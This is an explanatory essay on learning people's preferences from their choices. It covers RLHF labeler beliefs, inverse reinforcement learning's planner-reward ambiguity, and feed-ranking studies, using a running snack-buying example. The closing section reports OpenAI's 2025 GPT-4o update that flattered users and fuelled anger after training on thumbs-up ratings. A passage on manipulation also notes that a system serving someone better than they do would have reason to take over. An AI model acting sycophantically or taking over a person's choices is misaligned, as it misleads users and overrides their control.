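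*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) develops that second system. It adds a ranking of lotteries whose prizes each come with a state of the world, such as "crisps while the fruit is ripe" and "crisps while the fruit is spoilt". Ana can't choose between these two in her kitchen, because she doesn't control the state of the fruit, but somebody could ask her which she prefers. If she is indifferent, the 80 percent reading is wrong, since it makes the crisps worth 15 in one case and 3.75 in the other. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to extend preferences beyond choices in this way, which means the observer needs Ana's testimony about hypothetical options to interpret what she actually chose.

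### What labelers believe about the system they are training

Developers face a version of this problem when they train AI systems on the judgments of labelers, people who choose the better of two outputs. Labelers may choose differently depending on what they think the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from the cliff. A labeler who thinks the car drives perfectly will favor the cliff road. If the finished car drives less well than that, it has learned to take a road where it is likely to fall.

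In their model, a labeler compares two clips by how good each action would be for the agent the labeler imagines, which may differ from the real one. They measure the labeler's error against the beliefs that would lead to the best trained agent. Suppose the labeler misjudges the long-run value of one action in one situation by δ. In a simple setting with noiseless labels, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where each future step counts γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the error.

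Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea on a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs, where simulated labelers judged an agent that sometimes moved at random. Labelers who knew how often the agent moved at random produced the highest average return at three of the four rates tested. When the agent never moved at random, a labeler who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for one who expected random moves half the time. When the agent moved at random half the time, a labeler who knew this produced −7.36, compared with −8.45 for one who expected no random moves. The exception came when the agent moved at random 10 percent of the time. There, a labeler who expected no random moves produced 3.11, compared with 1.47 for one who knew the true rate.

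They also ran a study with people, using clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, all of them legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The analysis used 46 from each group, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

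The labels alone don't show why the crash video had this effect. It may have lowered people's opinion of the car or made them care more about safety, and either change would shift their labels in the same direction. The researchers tried to check by asking participants which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 scored the answers for safety concerns, and the crash group's answers reflected worse on the car. This supports the idea that the video lowered their opinion of the car, but people who had only become more worried about safety might also have listed more safety skills.

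Developers who follow the study's practical advice don't need to infer labelers' beliefs. They should tell labelers about a system's limits, or show them representative examples of its current behavior, before the labelers judge it. Ana's system could similarly show her the inside of a pear before she chooses. The examples must be representative, because a developer could steer the labels by hiding a system's failures.

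### Clips that show how things turn out

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, try to recover people's goals without correcting their beliefs. They consider people who compare short clips of an agent's behavior, and propose that a person scores a clip by adding up the rewards within it and then adding a guess at what will follow:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T).

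Here r is the reward for each state and action in the clip, and V is how well the person expects things to go from the final state. False beliefs can distort V while leaving r intact. Someone watching a robot look for treasure may like to see it walk left, away from the treasure, because she thinks it will leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. She then gives the left edge a high V, so a learner that fits both r and V need not conclude that she wants the robot to stand there.

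The learner can separate the two quantities because clips show outcomes as well as actions. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels and only the rewards along the way can explain the choice. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the learner recovers the right goals under two assumptions. A reward function must be able to express what the person wants over the long run, and the person must rank clips exactly as they would rank the futures they imagine following from each clip. The person imagines these futures using one fixed picture of how the world works, in which a clip's final state makes no difference to the very long run.

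In a simulation, two artificial people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the shared goal from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to a tenth of the reward range. It learned faster when the two clips in a comparison ended in the same state.

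The proof depends on people scoring clips in the way the model describes. Marklund and Van Roy show that their learner, like the two older methods they compare it with, can infer the wrong preferences if a person instead judges each move by how far it falls short of the best move and has false beliefs about the world. The learner would find a set of rewards that fits all the person's choices perfectly, with V at zero everywhere, and would conclude that she likes walking into the left-hand wall. Her choices fit both that description and the true one, just as Ana's choices fit both columns of the table.

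A system may also be unsure of the facts a person based a choice on. Ana might smell that the fruit is ripe while her system has only a delivery date to go on. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that must estimate the hidden state of the world with an imperfect model. They assume that the labels reflect correct beliefs, so their result doesn't cover labelers who are wrong about the world. Their upper limit on the error in the learned reward has a statistical part that roughly halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. Another part comes from the learner's mistaken estimates of the state, such as whether the fruit was ripe, and more comparisons don't directly reduce it. The guarantee also requires that the model's errors not build up too quickly over time, and the experiments used synthetic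 data.

### Would it be enough to ask?

In the kitchen example, one number from Ana would be enough. If she truthfully says she thought there was a 50 percent chance of ripe fruit, then ripe fruit is worth 10 to her, crisps are worth 6, and the system should serve fruit. Strict revealed preference theory excludes such reports, but someone building the system has no reason to exclude them.

Checking the report is harder, because offering Ana money for accuracy can bring back the original problem. The money may be worth more to her in one state than in another. Baccelli describes an election expert who believes a candidate will win but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payout would matter to her afterwards. Anyone who relied on her bets would be misled, while asking her directly might get the right answer. Careful design can help in some of these cases. Karni's *Elicitation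 of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (1999) presents an experiment for eliciting the beliefs of people whose utilities vary with the state, provided they obey the axioms of expected utility.

A sincere answer can also fail to report the belief a person acted on. When asked on Sunday, Ana may think about it and say 70 percent, though on Tuesday evening she took the crisps with a vague sense that the fruit had probably gone off. If she acted on 50 percent, the system should serve fruit. But if it relies on her answer, it will conclude that she knew the true odds and preferred crisps anyway, and it will keep serving crisps. The system needs the belief behind her choice, and she may have formed the one she reports only when somebody asked.

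Ana's belief about how ripe the fruit was is hidden, but it belongs no lower than the third row of the yardstick, because complete knowledge of how her brain works would show what she expected when she looked at the fruit. The rule about which differences between options may matter belongs in the bottom row, because a full account of how the blue bowl affects her would still leave open whether the system should cater to that effect. In practice, builders will have to rely heavily on what people tell them about their own minds. If they accept Ana's report of how ripe she thought the fruit was, they can't dismiss her report of how much she enjoyed the crisps merely because enjoyment is private.

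## Separate what a person wants from how well they choose

The calculation about ripe and spoilt fruit assumed that Ana always takes the option she scores higher. Real people grab whatever is nearest, lose track of what they have eaten, give in to temptation, and sometimes pick the worse option for no apparent reason. A system that infers wants from choices therefore needs an assumption about how wants lead to choices, even if it is only that people usually choose what they want more.

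Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as having two parts: a reward function, R, for what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the person's good sense, biases and lapses. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the person's complete policy, π:

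p(R) = π.

A system can learn about π by watching Ana. To give her what she wants, it has to infer R from π, and the R it infers depends on the p it assumes.

### Three readings of the same 80 evenings

Researchers most often assume a softmax planner, under which a person usually picks what is worth more to them but sometimes slips. If crisps are worth c to Ana and fruit is worth f, then

P(crisps) = e^(βc) / (e^(βc) + e^(βf)).

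The number β is her rationality. At zero she picks at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks the better snack. If β were negative, she would tend to pick the worse one. Rearranging the formula gives

ln [P(crisps) / P(fruit)] = β(c − f).

Ana took crisps four times as often as fruit, so the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39.

| Assumed rationality β | How much more crisps are worth than fruit | Predicted share of crisps |
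| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 80% |
| −1 | −1.39 (fruit is worth more) | 80% |

Every row fits her record equally well, and another thousand evenings at the same rate would not favor one row over another.

The first two rows put Ana's preference on different scales, but the system should buy crisps in both. The difference in scale can change the decision when her rationality varies from one kind of choice to another. Suppose she also takes the bakery's bread over the supermarket's on 90 Saturdays out of 100, and the budget covers only one of her favorites. If her rationality is 1 in both kinds of choice, the bakery's bread is worth an extra 2.20 (the logarithm of 9) and the crisps an extra 1.39, so the system should buy the bread. If she is more careful on Saturdays and her rationality there is 2, the bakery's bread is worth only 1.10 extra, so the system should buy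 the crisps.

The order of Ana's preferences can reverse even without the third row's implausible assumption that she leans toward what she likes less. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who attend only partly to what they are comparing and otherwise fall back on a default. The logarithm of the odds equals attention times the difference in worth, plus the default. If the crisps' place at the front of the cupboard adds 2.39 in their favor and attention is 1, Ana's record implies that she likes fruit better by 1.00. A habit would have the same effect. The paper proves that for any wants and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the comparisons exactly. Neither a larger reward model nor more comparisons of the same kind can resolve this ambiguity.

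### Any wants fit any behavior

Softmax is only one family of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, as they note, because a planner can output the same policy whatever reward function it receives. If the planner always outputs Ana's actual policy, her behavior is compatible with her wanting crisps, fruit, or anything else.

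The theorem assumes that the observer has perfect knowledge of Ana's surroundings and of her policy, including how she would answer if someone asked whether the crisps were a mistake. That is far more than any kitchen system will ever know. Since the observer can already predict everything she does, it would learn nothing more by watching her for longer.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, is harmless because the ranking stays the same. If two reward functions look alike only because a person always faces the same surroundings, an observer can tell them apart by watching the person elsewhere, provided the person chooses optimally, but this may not help if the person may choose badly.

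Three very simple pairs of planner and reward function fit any policy. The proofs use policies that assign one action to each situation, but such a policy can still describe Ana's changing choices if each evening, with its own history, counts as a separate situation.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Ana | What a system should do for her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores rewards and outputs her actual policy | Zero for everything | She wants nothing | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
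| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake | Help her do exactly what she would do anyway |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake | Stop her from doing it |

The greedy pair is roughly the literal behaviorist's view of Ana. The other two are absurd, but her behavior doesn't show that. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. Ana's behavior is a fact about how things are, and calling some of it a mistake requires a standard for how she ought to choose.

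A functionalist may object that a want is a state that does something, so if Ana's planner ignores every reward, she has no real wants. That seems right, and it shows a limit of the theorem, which covers everything in a complete policy (the second row of the yardstick) but not everything in a complete account of her brain. Knowing how her brain works might rule out some pairs, but someone would still have to say which part of the mechanism counts as wanting.

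### What a wrong reading could cost

The regret of a policy is how far it falls short of the best possible policy for a given reward function. If a system acts for Ana without knowing her reward function, its regret in the worst case has a lower limit:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)).

Here π is the system's own policy. Whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

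Pairing a reward function R with its opposite shows why. Whatever a policy gains under R it loses under −R, so its two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, and at least one of them must be half that gap or more. Suppose either crisps are worth 1 to Ana and fruit −1, or the reverse. A system that always serves crisps has no regret in the first case and a regret of 2 per evening in the second. Alternating between crisps and fruit gives an average regret of 1 per evening in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less.

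Everitt and colleagues had already published the bound in 2017 for AI systems that receive corrupted rewards, as a referee pointed out in a report on the paper that NeurIPS published in 2018. The bound also describes the worst case. A system with any good reason to think that Ana likes what she eats will do much better than half in expectation, but that reason has to come from something other than her policy.

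The split between planner and reward function also affects what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system overrides people's wants when it puts them in situations where their own behavior serves those wants badly. An advertisement that gets Ana to buy crisps might inform her or manipulate her, and under this definition we need to know her reward function to tell which. Nothing could manipulate her on the greedy reading, since she wants whatever she ends up doing. On the anti-greedy reading, a helpful system would take the shopping away from her altogether. Even with a sensible reward function, a system that could serve Ana's wants better than she does would have a reason to take over, which is an uncomfortable implication of the definition.

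### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference would also rule out the silly readings of Ana. They measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

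For any pair that fits Ana, running the planner on the reward function produces her policy, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. If we add a line to that shortest program that sets every reward to zero, we get the first pair in the table. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs take only a few more lines. All three are therefore within a few lines of the shortest program for any pair that fits her.

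Simplicity wouldn't single out the true pair even if the most compact description of Ana's behavior included her real wants and weaknesses. The true pair would then be about as simple as the silly ones, beating them by a few lines at most. It also always has a rival of nearly the same length, made by putting a minus sign in front of her rewards and another inside the planner. The two signs cancel, so the rival pair produces the same behavior, but under it Ana wants the opposite of what she really wants.

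Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the silly ones. A reasonable account of Ana has to identify her biases and include how large each one is in each situation, while the silly pairs just copy her behavior. Psychologists have found, for example, that people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking of the last digits of their social security number, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because simplicity is already useless as a guide if the pairs are equally simple.

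All of this depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for Ana's true planner and reward function, while every other pair takes a very long program. Simplicity would then pick the right pair, but the designer would have to know that pair already. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same pair differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. The result therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like adding a minus sign take little code, and the paper relies on intuition to judge how little is enough. A NeurIPS referee objected to an earlier version because, if the constant is large, an enormous number of programs count as nearly simplest, and being among them means little. The referee still expected the central claim to hold.

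Other measures of simplicity don't do better. Counting running time as well as program length leaves the silly pairs competitive. Requiring a simple reward function favors the pair with no rewards, and requiring a simple planner favors the pair with the greedy planner. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it should let in other pairs that mix them.

Physics also has rival theories that no data can separate. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish it from Einstein's theory, and for making predictions it hardly matters which one a physicist uses. Two theories of Ana's wants can also make identical predictions forever, but a system will use its theory to decide what to do, and if that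 theory is wrong, it may fill her kitchen with the wrong food. This weakens the comparison between preferences and electrons, because the builders of Ana's system can't accept the uncertainty about what lies behind the data that physicists can sometimes live with.

### The same problem in econometrics

Econometricians encountered a version of this problem independently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer rewards from sequences of choices, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both arrived at the softmax formula, but they explain the randomness in it differently. Economists usually assume that people always choose the best option, given reasons that the observer can't see. For example, Ana may have had a salty lunch on the days when she took fruit in the evening. Some machine learning methods instead treat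 the randomness as error.

Both explanations predict 80 evenings of crisps, but they lead to different shopping lists for Ana. Take fruit to be worth 0 to her and crisps 1.39, with rationality at 1. If she has hidden reasons, having both snacks in the house gives her an average of ln 5, or 1.61, per evening, compared with 1.39 for crisps alone, so the system should buy both. If the fruit evenings are slips, having both gives her an average of only 1.11, and she would do better with only crisps in the house.

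Rawat and Rust also show how to fit anyone's behavior perfectly, by setting the reward for each action to the natural logarithm of the fraction of the time the person takes it. For Ana, that makes crisps worth −0.22 and fruit −1.61, and the softmax rule then reproduces her 80/20 split. This method closely resembles the greedy pair, since it rewards her for whatever she tends to do.

The recipe goes wrong because it credits an action with everything that follows from it. Suppose Ana cuts up a melon every Sunday, either because she enjoys cutting it or because she only wants it ready for the week. An observer can always shift reward from having the cut melon to the act of cutting it and still predict the same behavior. But the difference matters if the system starts ordering melons that are already cut, which would save her a chore if she only wants the melon ready but take away a pleasure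 if she enjoys cutting it.

Economists deal with this by fixing some rewards in advance, for instance by assuming that doing nothing is worth zero in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is not harmless. If it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the model fits perfectly. An experiment that observes someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant, but the proof again assumes that the observer knows how the person chooses. An observer can't take Ana's goal for granted, but can sometimes fix other people's rewards and infer the rest. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so economists have used where they serve to infer what the players believe about their chances.

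Some predictions don't require separating what a person wants from how well they choose. Rawat and Rust point to work showing that certain counterfactual predictions (predictions about situations that haven't occurred) are the same for every reward function that fits the data. Suppose Ana's cupboard also held nuts, and in 100 evenings she took crisps 60 times, nuts 25 times and fruit 15 times. Under softmax, if the nuts ran out, she would take crisps on 80 percent of evenings, however rational she is. But whether she would be better off without the nuts depends on which reading of her choices is right.

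A system that only had to forecast Ana's behavior could often ignore the hidden variable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that training AI systems on people's comparisons can produce useful behavior, but that the learned rewards don't measure anyone's welfare unless someone can justify that interpretation.

### When the person is still finding out what they like

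So far, Ana has known her own tastes. Suppose she moves to a country where the shops sell snacks she has never tried, so her choices in the first weeks are partly experiments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees what such a learner does but not how rewarding each choice is.

In one of their models, the learner is "no-regret", which means the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero over time. The observer can do nearly as well as the learner by always guessing that the latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does. But the observer can't learn much else. If Ana settles on rice crackers and eats them every evening, she may value nothing else, or she may like every snack in the shop equally. Her choices are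 the same in both cases, so when the shop runs out, they won't show whether the system should buy something else or leave the shelf empty.

In the other model, Ana chooses by a softmax rule based on her current estimates, which gradually approach the truth. The observer counts how often she picks each snack, takes logarithms and divides by β. If her estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error also shrinks toward zero, and the observer learns how much she likes every snack, including the ones she rarely eats. The guarantee is weaker when some snacks appear very rarely in her record.

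Someone who chooses perfectly therefore reveals less than someone who makes mistakes in a known way, because the mistakes show how the other options compare. But the observer needs to know β, and if Ana sometimes picks a pear by default or as an experiment, the same calculation gives the wrong answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that softmax doesn't capture the real limits on human rationality, and leave better models for later work.

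### People do this every day

One reply is that people constantly work out what others want. Ana's sister could guess without a theorem that Ana likes crisps and wishes she ate fewer. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. He thinks most wants serve more basic ones, so a system that knew some of Ana's wants could work out many others.

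This is a good account of how to extend a partial picture of someone's wants, but it needs one to start from. De Font-Reaulx notes that when Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf, he may want anchovies or may have mistaken them for tuna. If we knew that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake would seem more likely. But somebody must have learned that from Ben's earlier behavior, perhaps from the face he made or something he said, and interpreting that behavior also required an assumption about how it relates to his wants.

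Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people read each other well and conclude that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. This reply therefore relies on assumptions to fill in the hidden variable, though they may be very good ones. How people interpret each other is also observable, so a system trained on thousands of judgments about who made a mistake could learn to judge Ana as her neighbors would. It could then predict what people would say she wants, but its builders would have to decide to treat that as what she does want.

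People sometimes agree strongly about which choices are mistakes. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes that if people tried heroin, they would behave as though they wanted it, so a system could conclude that everyone who refuses it is making a mistake. Almost nobody would accept that conclusion, though it fits the behavior. Agreement is weaker in the studies Armstrong and Mindermann cite, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, people disagreed about which choices in a gambling puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Ana's snacks are probably closer to the gambling puzzle than to heroin, since her sister may see a lapse where a friend sees someone enjoying her evening.

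People also read each other's enjoyment every day, again using shared assumptions. If this everyday skill at reading people is good enough evidence for a preference-based target, it should count in favor of a hedonic one too.

### Models trained on human text

Language models may have already learned these shared assumptions from training text, which is full of people explaining, excusing and criticizing what others do. Given a description of Ana's evenings and her Sunday notes, a model is likely to produce an explanation that mentions habits and good intentions, and very unlikely to produce one in which she is trying to get the snack she likes least. This may be the most useful reply for a builder, because nobody has to write the assumptions down.

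More text alone isn't enough to determine what a person wants, though. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce the same archive of records about a person, who prefers different actions in each. Any method that uses only the archive must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the archive is. According to the paper, direct and reliable declarations of preference can distinguish the worlds, as can interventions or justified limits on which worlds to consider.

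The many declarations in human text don't give a model what it needs, because Ana's policy already includes everything she would declare. Treating some of her declarations as reliable is an assumption about her planner. A language model makes such assumptions for its builders, which gives the hidden variable a value but doesn't remove it. The model also inherits the disagreements in its training text, which includes the views of both dieticians and people who love crisps.

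### Assuming some noise and getting on with it

Engineers can reply that reward learning works. According to Rawat and Rust, a Google Maps project inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved its measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. They also report that models fitted to the untreated group in a field experiment have accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. One of the NeurIPS referees similarly objected that existing methods perform well enough without a guarantee of finding the true reward.

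Some of this success has a mathematical explanation. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the softmax model tolerates many kinds of error in its assumptions about how people choose, while a model on which people choose perfectly tolerates none. For example, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that an observer who assumes the wrong amount of noise can still rank policies correctly. This is why the first two rows of Ana's softmax table both lead to crisps.

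But this tolerance covers only the amount of noise. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that a very wide class of models is sensitive to arbitrarily small errors in what they assume about how much people care about the future, or about how people's actions change the world. Softmax also assumes that people's mistakes are random departures from what they want. If Ana chooses crisps by mistake every night, a softmax learner counts each choice as further evidence that she wants them.

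Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) considers a person observed on several tasks. Their behavior would still fit the theory that they want the opposite of what they seem to want and choose as badly as possible. To rule this out, the method pushes its estimate of how the person chooses toward choosing well. This assumption is modest and surely right for most of what people do, but it still stands in for an observation of how well the person chooses. It is least secure where a person may be consistently wrong, which is also where help would be most valuable.

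Accurate predictions can't confirm the assumption either. Rawat and Rust mention a softmax model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes in trips outside its training data. A model in which the drivers had exactly the opposite wants, and a planner that reversed them, would have predicted the same routes.

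## Choose between what people do and what they say they want

The builders of Ana's system can both watch what she does and ask her what she wants. The system would buy crisps for 80 days in 100 if it followed her behaviour in the evenings, and for 20 if it followed her Sunday notes. The builders have to decide which to follow, and watching her for longer won't settle it. Companies that rank social media posts or train chatbots face the same choice for millions of people, and some of the results are public.

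### The pantry and the submarine

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a kitchen much like Ana's. A "smart pantry" records what its owner eats in order to learn their preferences. It keeps milk in stock and orders samples of new foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and had dealt with this by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry gradually replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more of those, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. This happens even though the manufacturer only wants to make a pantry that people will enjoy over the long term.

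Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. The pantry predicts behavior, but its goal concerns a mental state that the data don't directly measure, so someone has to work backward from the behavior to the state. They compare this to sonar. A submarine commander wants to map the surrounding water but has only the times that sound pulses take to return. She can convert those times into distances using the speed of sound in seawater, about 1,500 meters per second, so an echo that returns after two seconds comes from an object 1,500 meters away. If she used the speed of sound in air, about 340 meters per second, she would place the object 340 meters away, and sending more pulses wouldn't correct the error.

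The comparison makes the kitchen example look easier than it is, because physicists can measure the speed of sound in water separately, while nobody can separately measure how much Ana wants crisps. By "preferences", Kleinberg and colleagues mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. They concede in a footnote that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, or even be sure what that would mean. Once someone has specified how much more thought Ana gives a choice, and in what conditions, what she would choose belongs in the second row of the yardstick, as part of her complete policy. But saying that the system should satisfy her deliberate choices over her quick ones requires a normative assumption.

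Their other main example, radiology, is easier in this respect because a fact about the patient's body makes a diagnosis right or wrong, even though doctors can rarely check it against anything but another expert's judgment. Radiologists may make as many as 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, so an algorithm that learns to predict their diagnoses will also learn the effects of their fatigue.

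### What the Sunday notes add

Ana writes her notes when she is away from the cupboard. They give the system a reason to suspect that her behavior in the evenings is misleading, which it couldn't learn from that behavior alone. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend collecting this kind of evidence from a small sample of people and using it to interpret everyone else's behavior. If surveys showed that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes regret it less, the pantry could apply that finding to owners who had never answered a survey.

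Meta already does something similar with short videos on Facebook. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey of randomly chosen viewers about how well a video matched their interests. Engineers trained a small model to predict the answers and added its score to the ranking system. When the company's earlier rules identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, surveyed viewers agreed 48.3 percent of the time. When the new model did so, they agreed 63.2 percent of the time. In tests with more than 10 million users, adding the score raised high survey ratings by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent.

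But Meta calls what the survey measures "true interests", and it treats the survey answers as correct when it calculates precision. If a viewer gives a documentary top marks because she would like to be someone who watches documentaries, the model learns that she is truly interested in them. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues note that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow shows. The researchers think companies rely too much on behavior, but they reject replacing it entirely with stated preferences, because people often can't explain what they prefer.

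Ana's notes have the same weakness, since she doesn't have to eat the fruit when she asks for it. She may also be answering a different question in her notes than in the evening. If she wants crisps most nights and knows she will eat any that are in the house, she might sensibly ask for fewer. Her notes then wouldn't conflict with her evening choices, because keeping fewer crisps in the house would be part of her plan. Buying crisps for 50 evenings as a compromise would defeat that plan.

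The words in a note also need interpreting. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in chatbot responses with how they rated 29,347 responses. The participants first scored the importance of attributes such as being factual, safe and creative. Yet the feature most strongly linked to their ratings was length, which the survey hadn't mentioned. Among responses to the same prompt, each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale.

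Whether people appeared to reward the attributes they said they valued depended on how the researchers measured those attributes. When they used features of the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words as a proxy for factual content, they found almost no average relation between stated priorities and ratings. But people who prioritized an attribute did give higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on it. This may be partly because participants perceived longer responses as more factual. Similarly, if Ana writes "something healthy", the system has to work out what she would count as healthy. A specific request is safer to rely on, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

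### What Twitter users engage with and what they want to see

Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting what each user would do with them, such as replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

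Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.022), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower (p = 0.005). The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24). They also made readers feel angrier, though slightly happier too. Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. People therefore preferred the algorithm if judged by time spent, but their ratings favored it only slightly overall and favored the chronological set for political tweets. The differences in ratings are small, so the study doesn't show that users hated their feeds.

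In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each reader by whether the reader wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A larger pool of tweets might have given different results.

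An audit of Facebook by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan found the opposite pattern for race and religion. The main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race or religion, though users said they valued those posts equally. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute this to the feed learning from quick, automatic choices. Consistent with that explanation, Facebook's friend suggestions, which learn from more deliberate choices, didn't show the same bias. So asking people reduced favoritism toward their own group in this study and may have increased it in the other. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favoritism may be partly deliberate. A designer who uses surveys to remove bias would have to decide whether a preference for one's own political side is a bias or a considered view.

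Different kinds of behavior can also conflict. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to express those people's values (an average correlation of 0.30), while posts the algorithm promoted tended not to (−0.15). The posts people liked or shared fit their values fairly well, but those they replied to hardly did, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The engagement data covered only 961 labeled events from 149 people. In a replication, the algorithm's choices fit Republicans' values slightly but still went against Democrats'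 values.

Comparing behaviors could therefore help the builders of Ana's system. If she grabs crisps without looking but puts fruit on a shopping list, the builders could give more weight to the list. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend such comparisons but point out that a less automatic choice can still be biased. To estimate what someone would choose with no automatic behavior, researchers need a psychological model that extends beyond the data.

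### The chatbot that people liked too much

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

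The update did well in most of OpenAI's own evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it on April 28. The company called the release the wrong decision and said it was its responsibility "to interpret that feedback correctly". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

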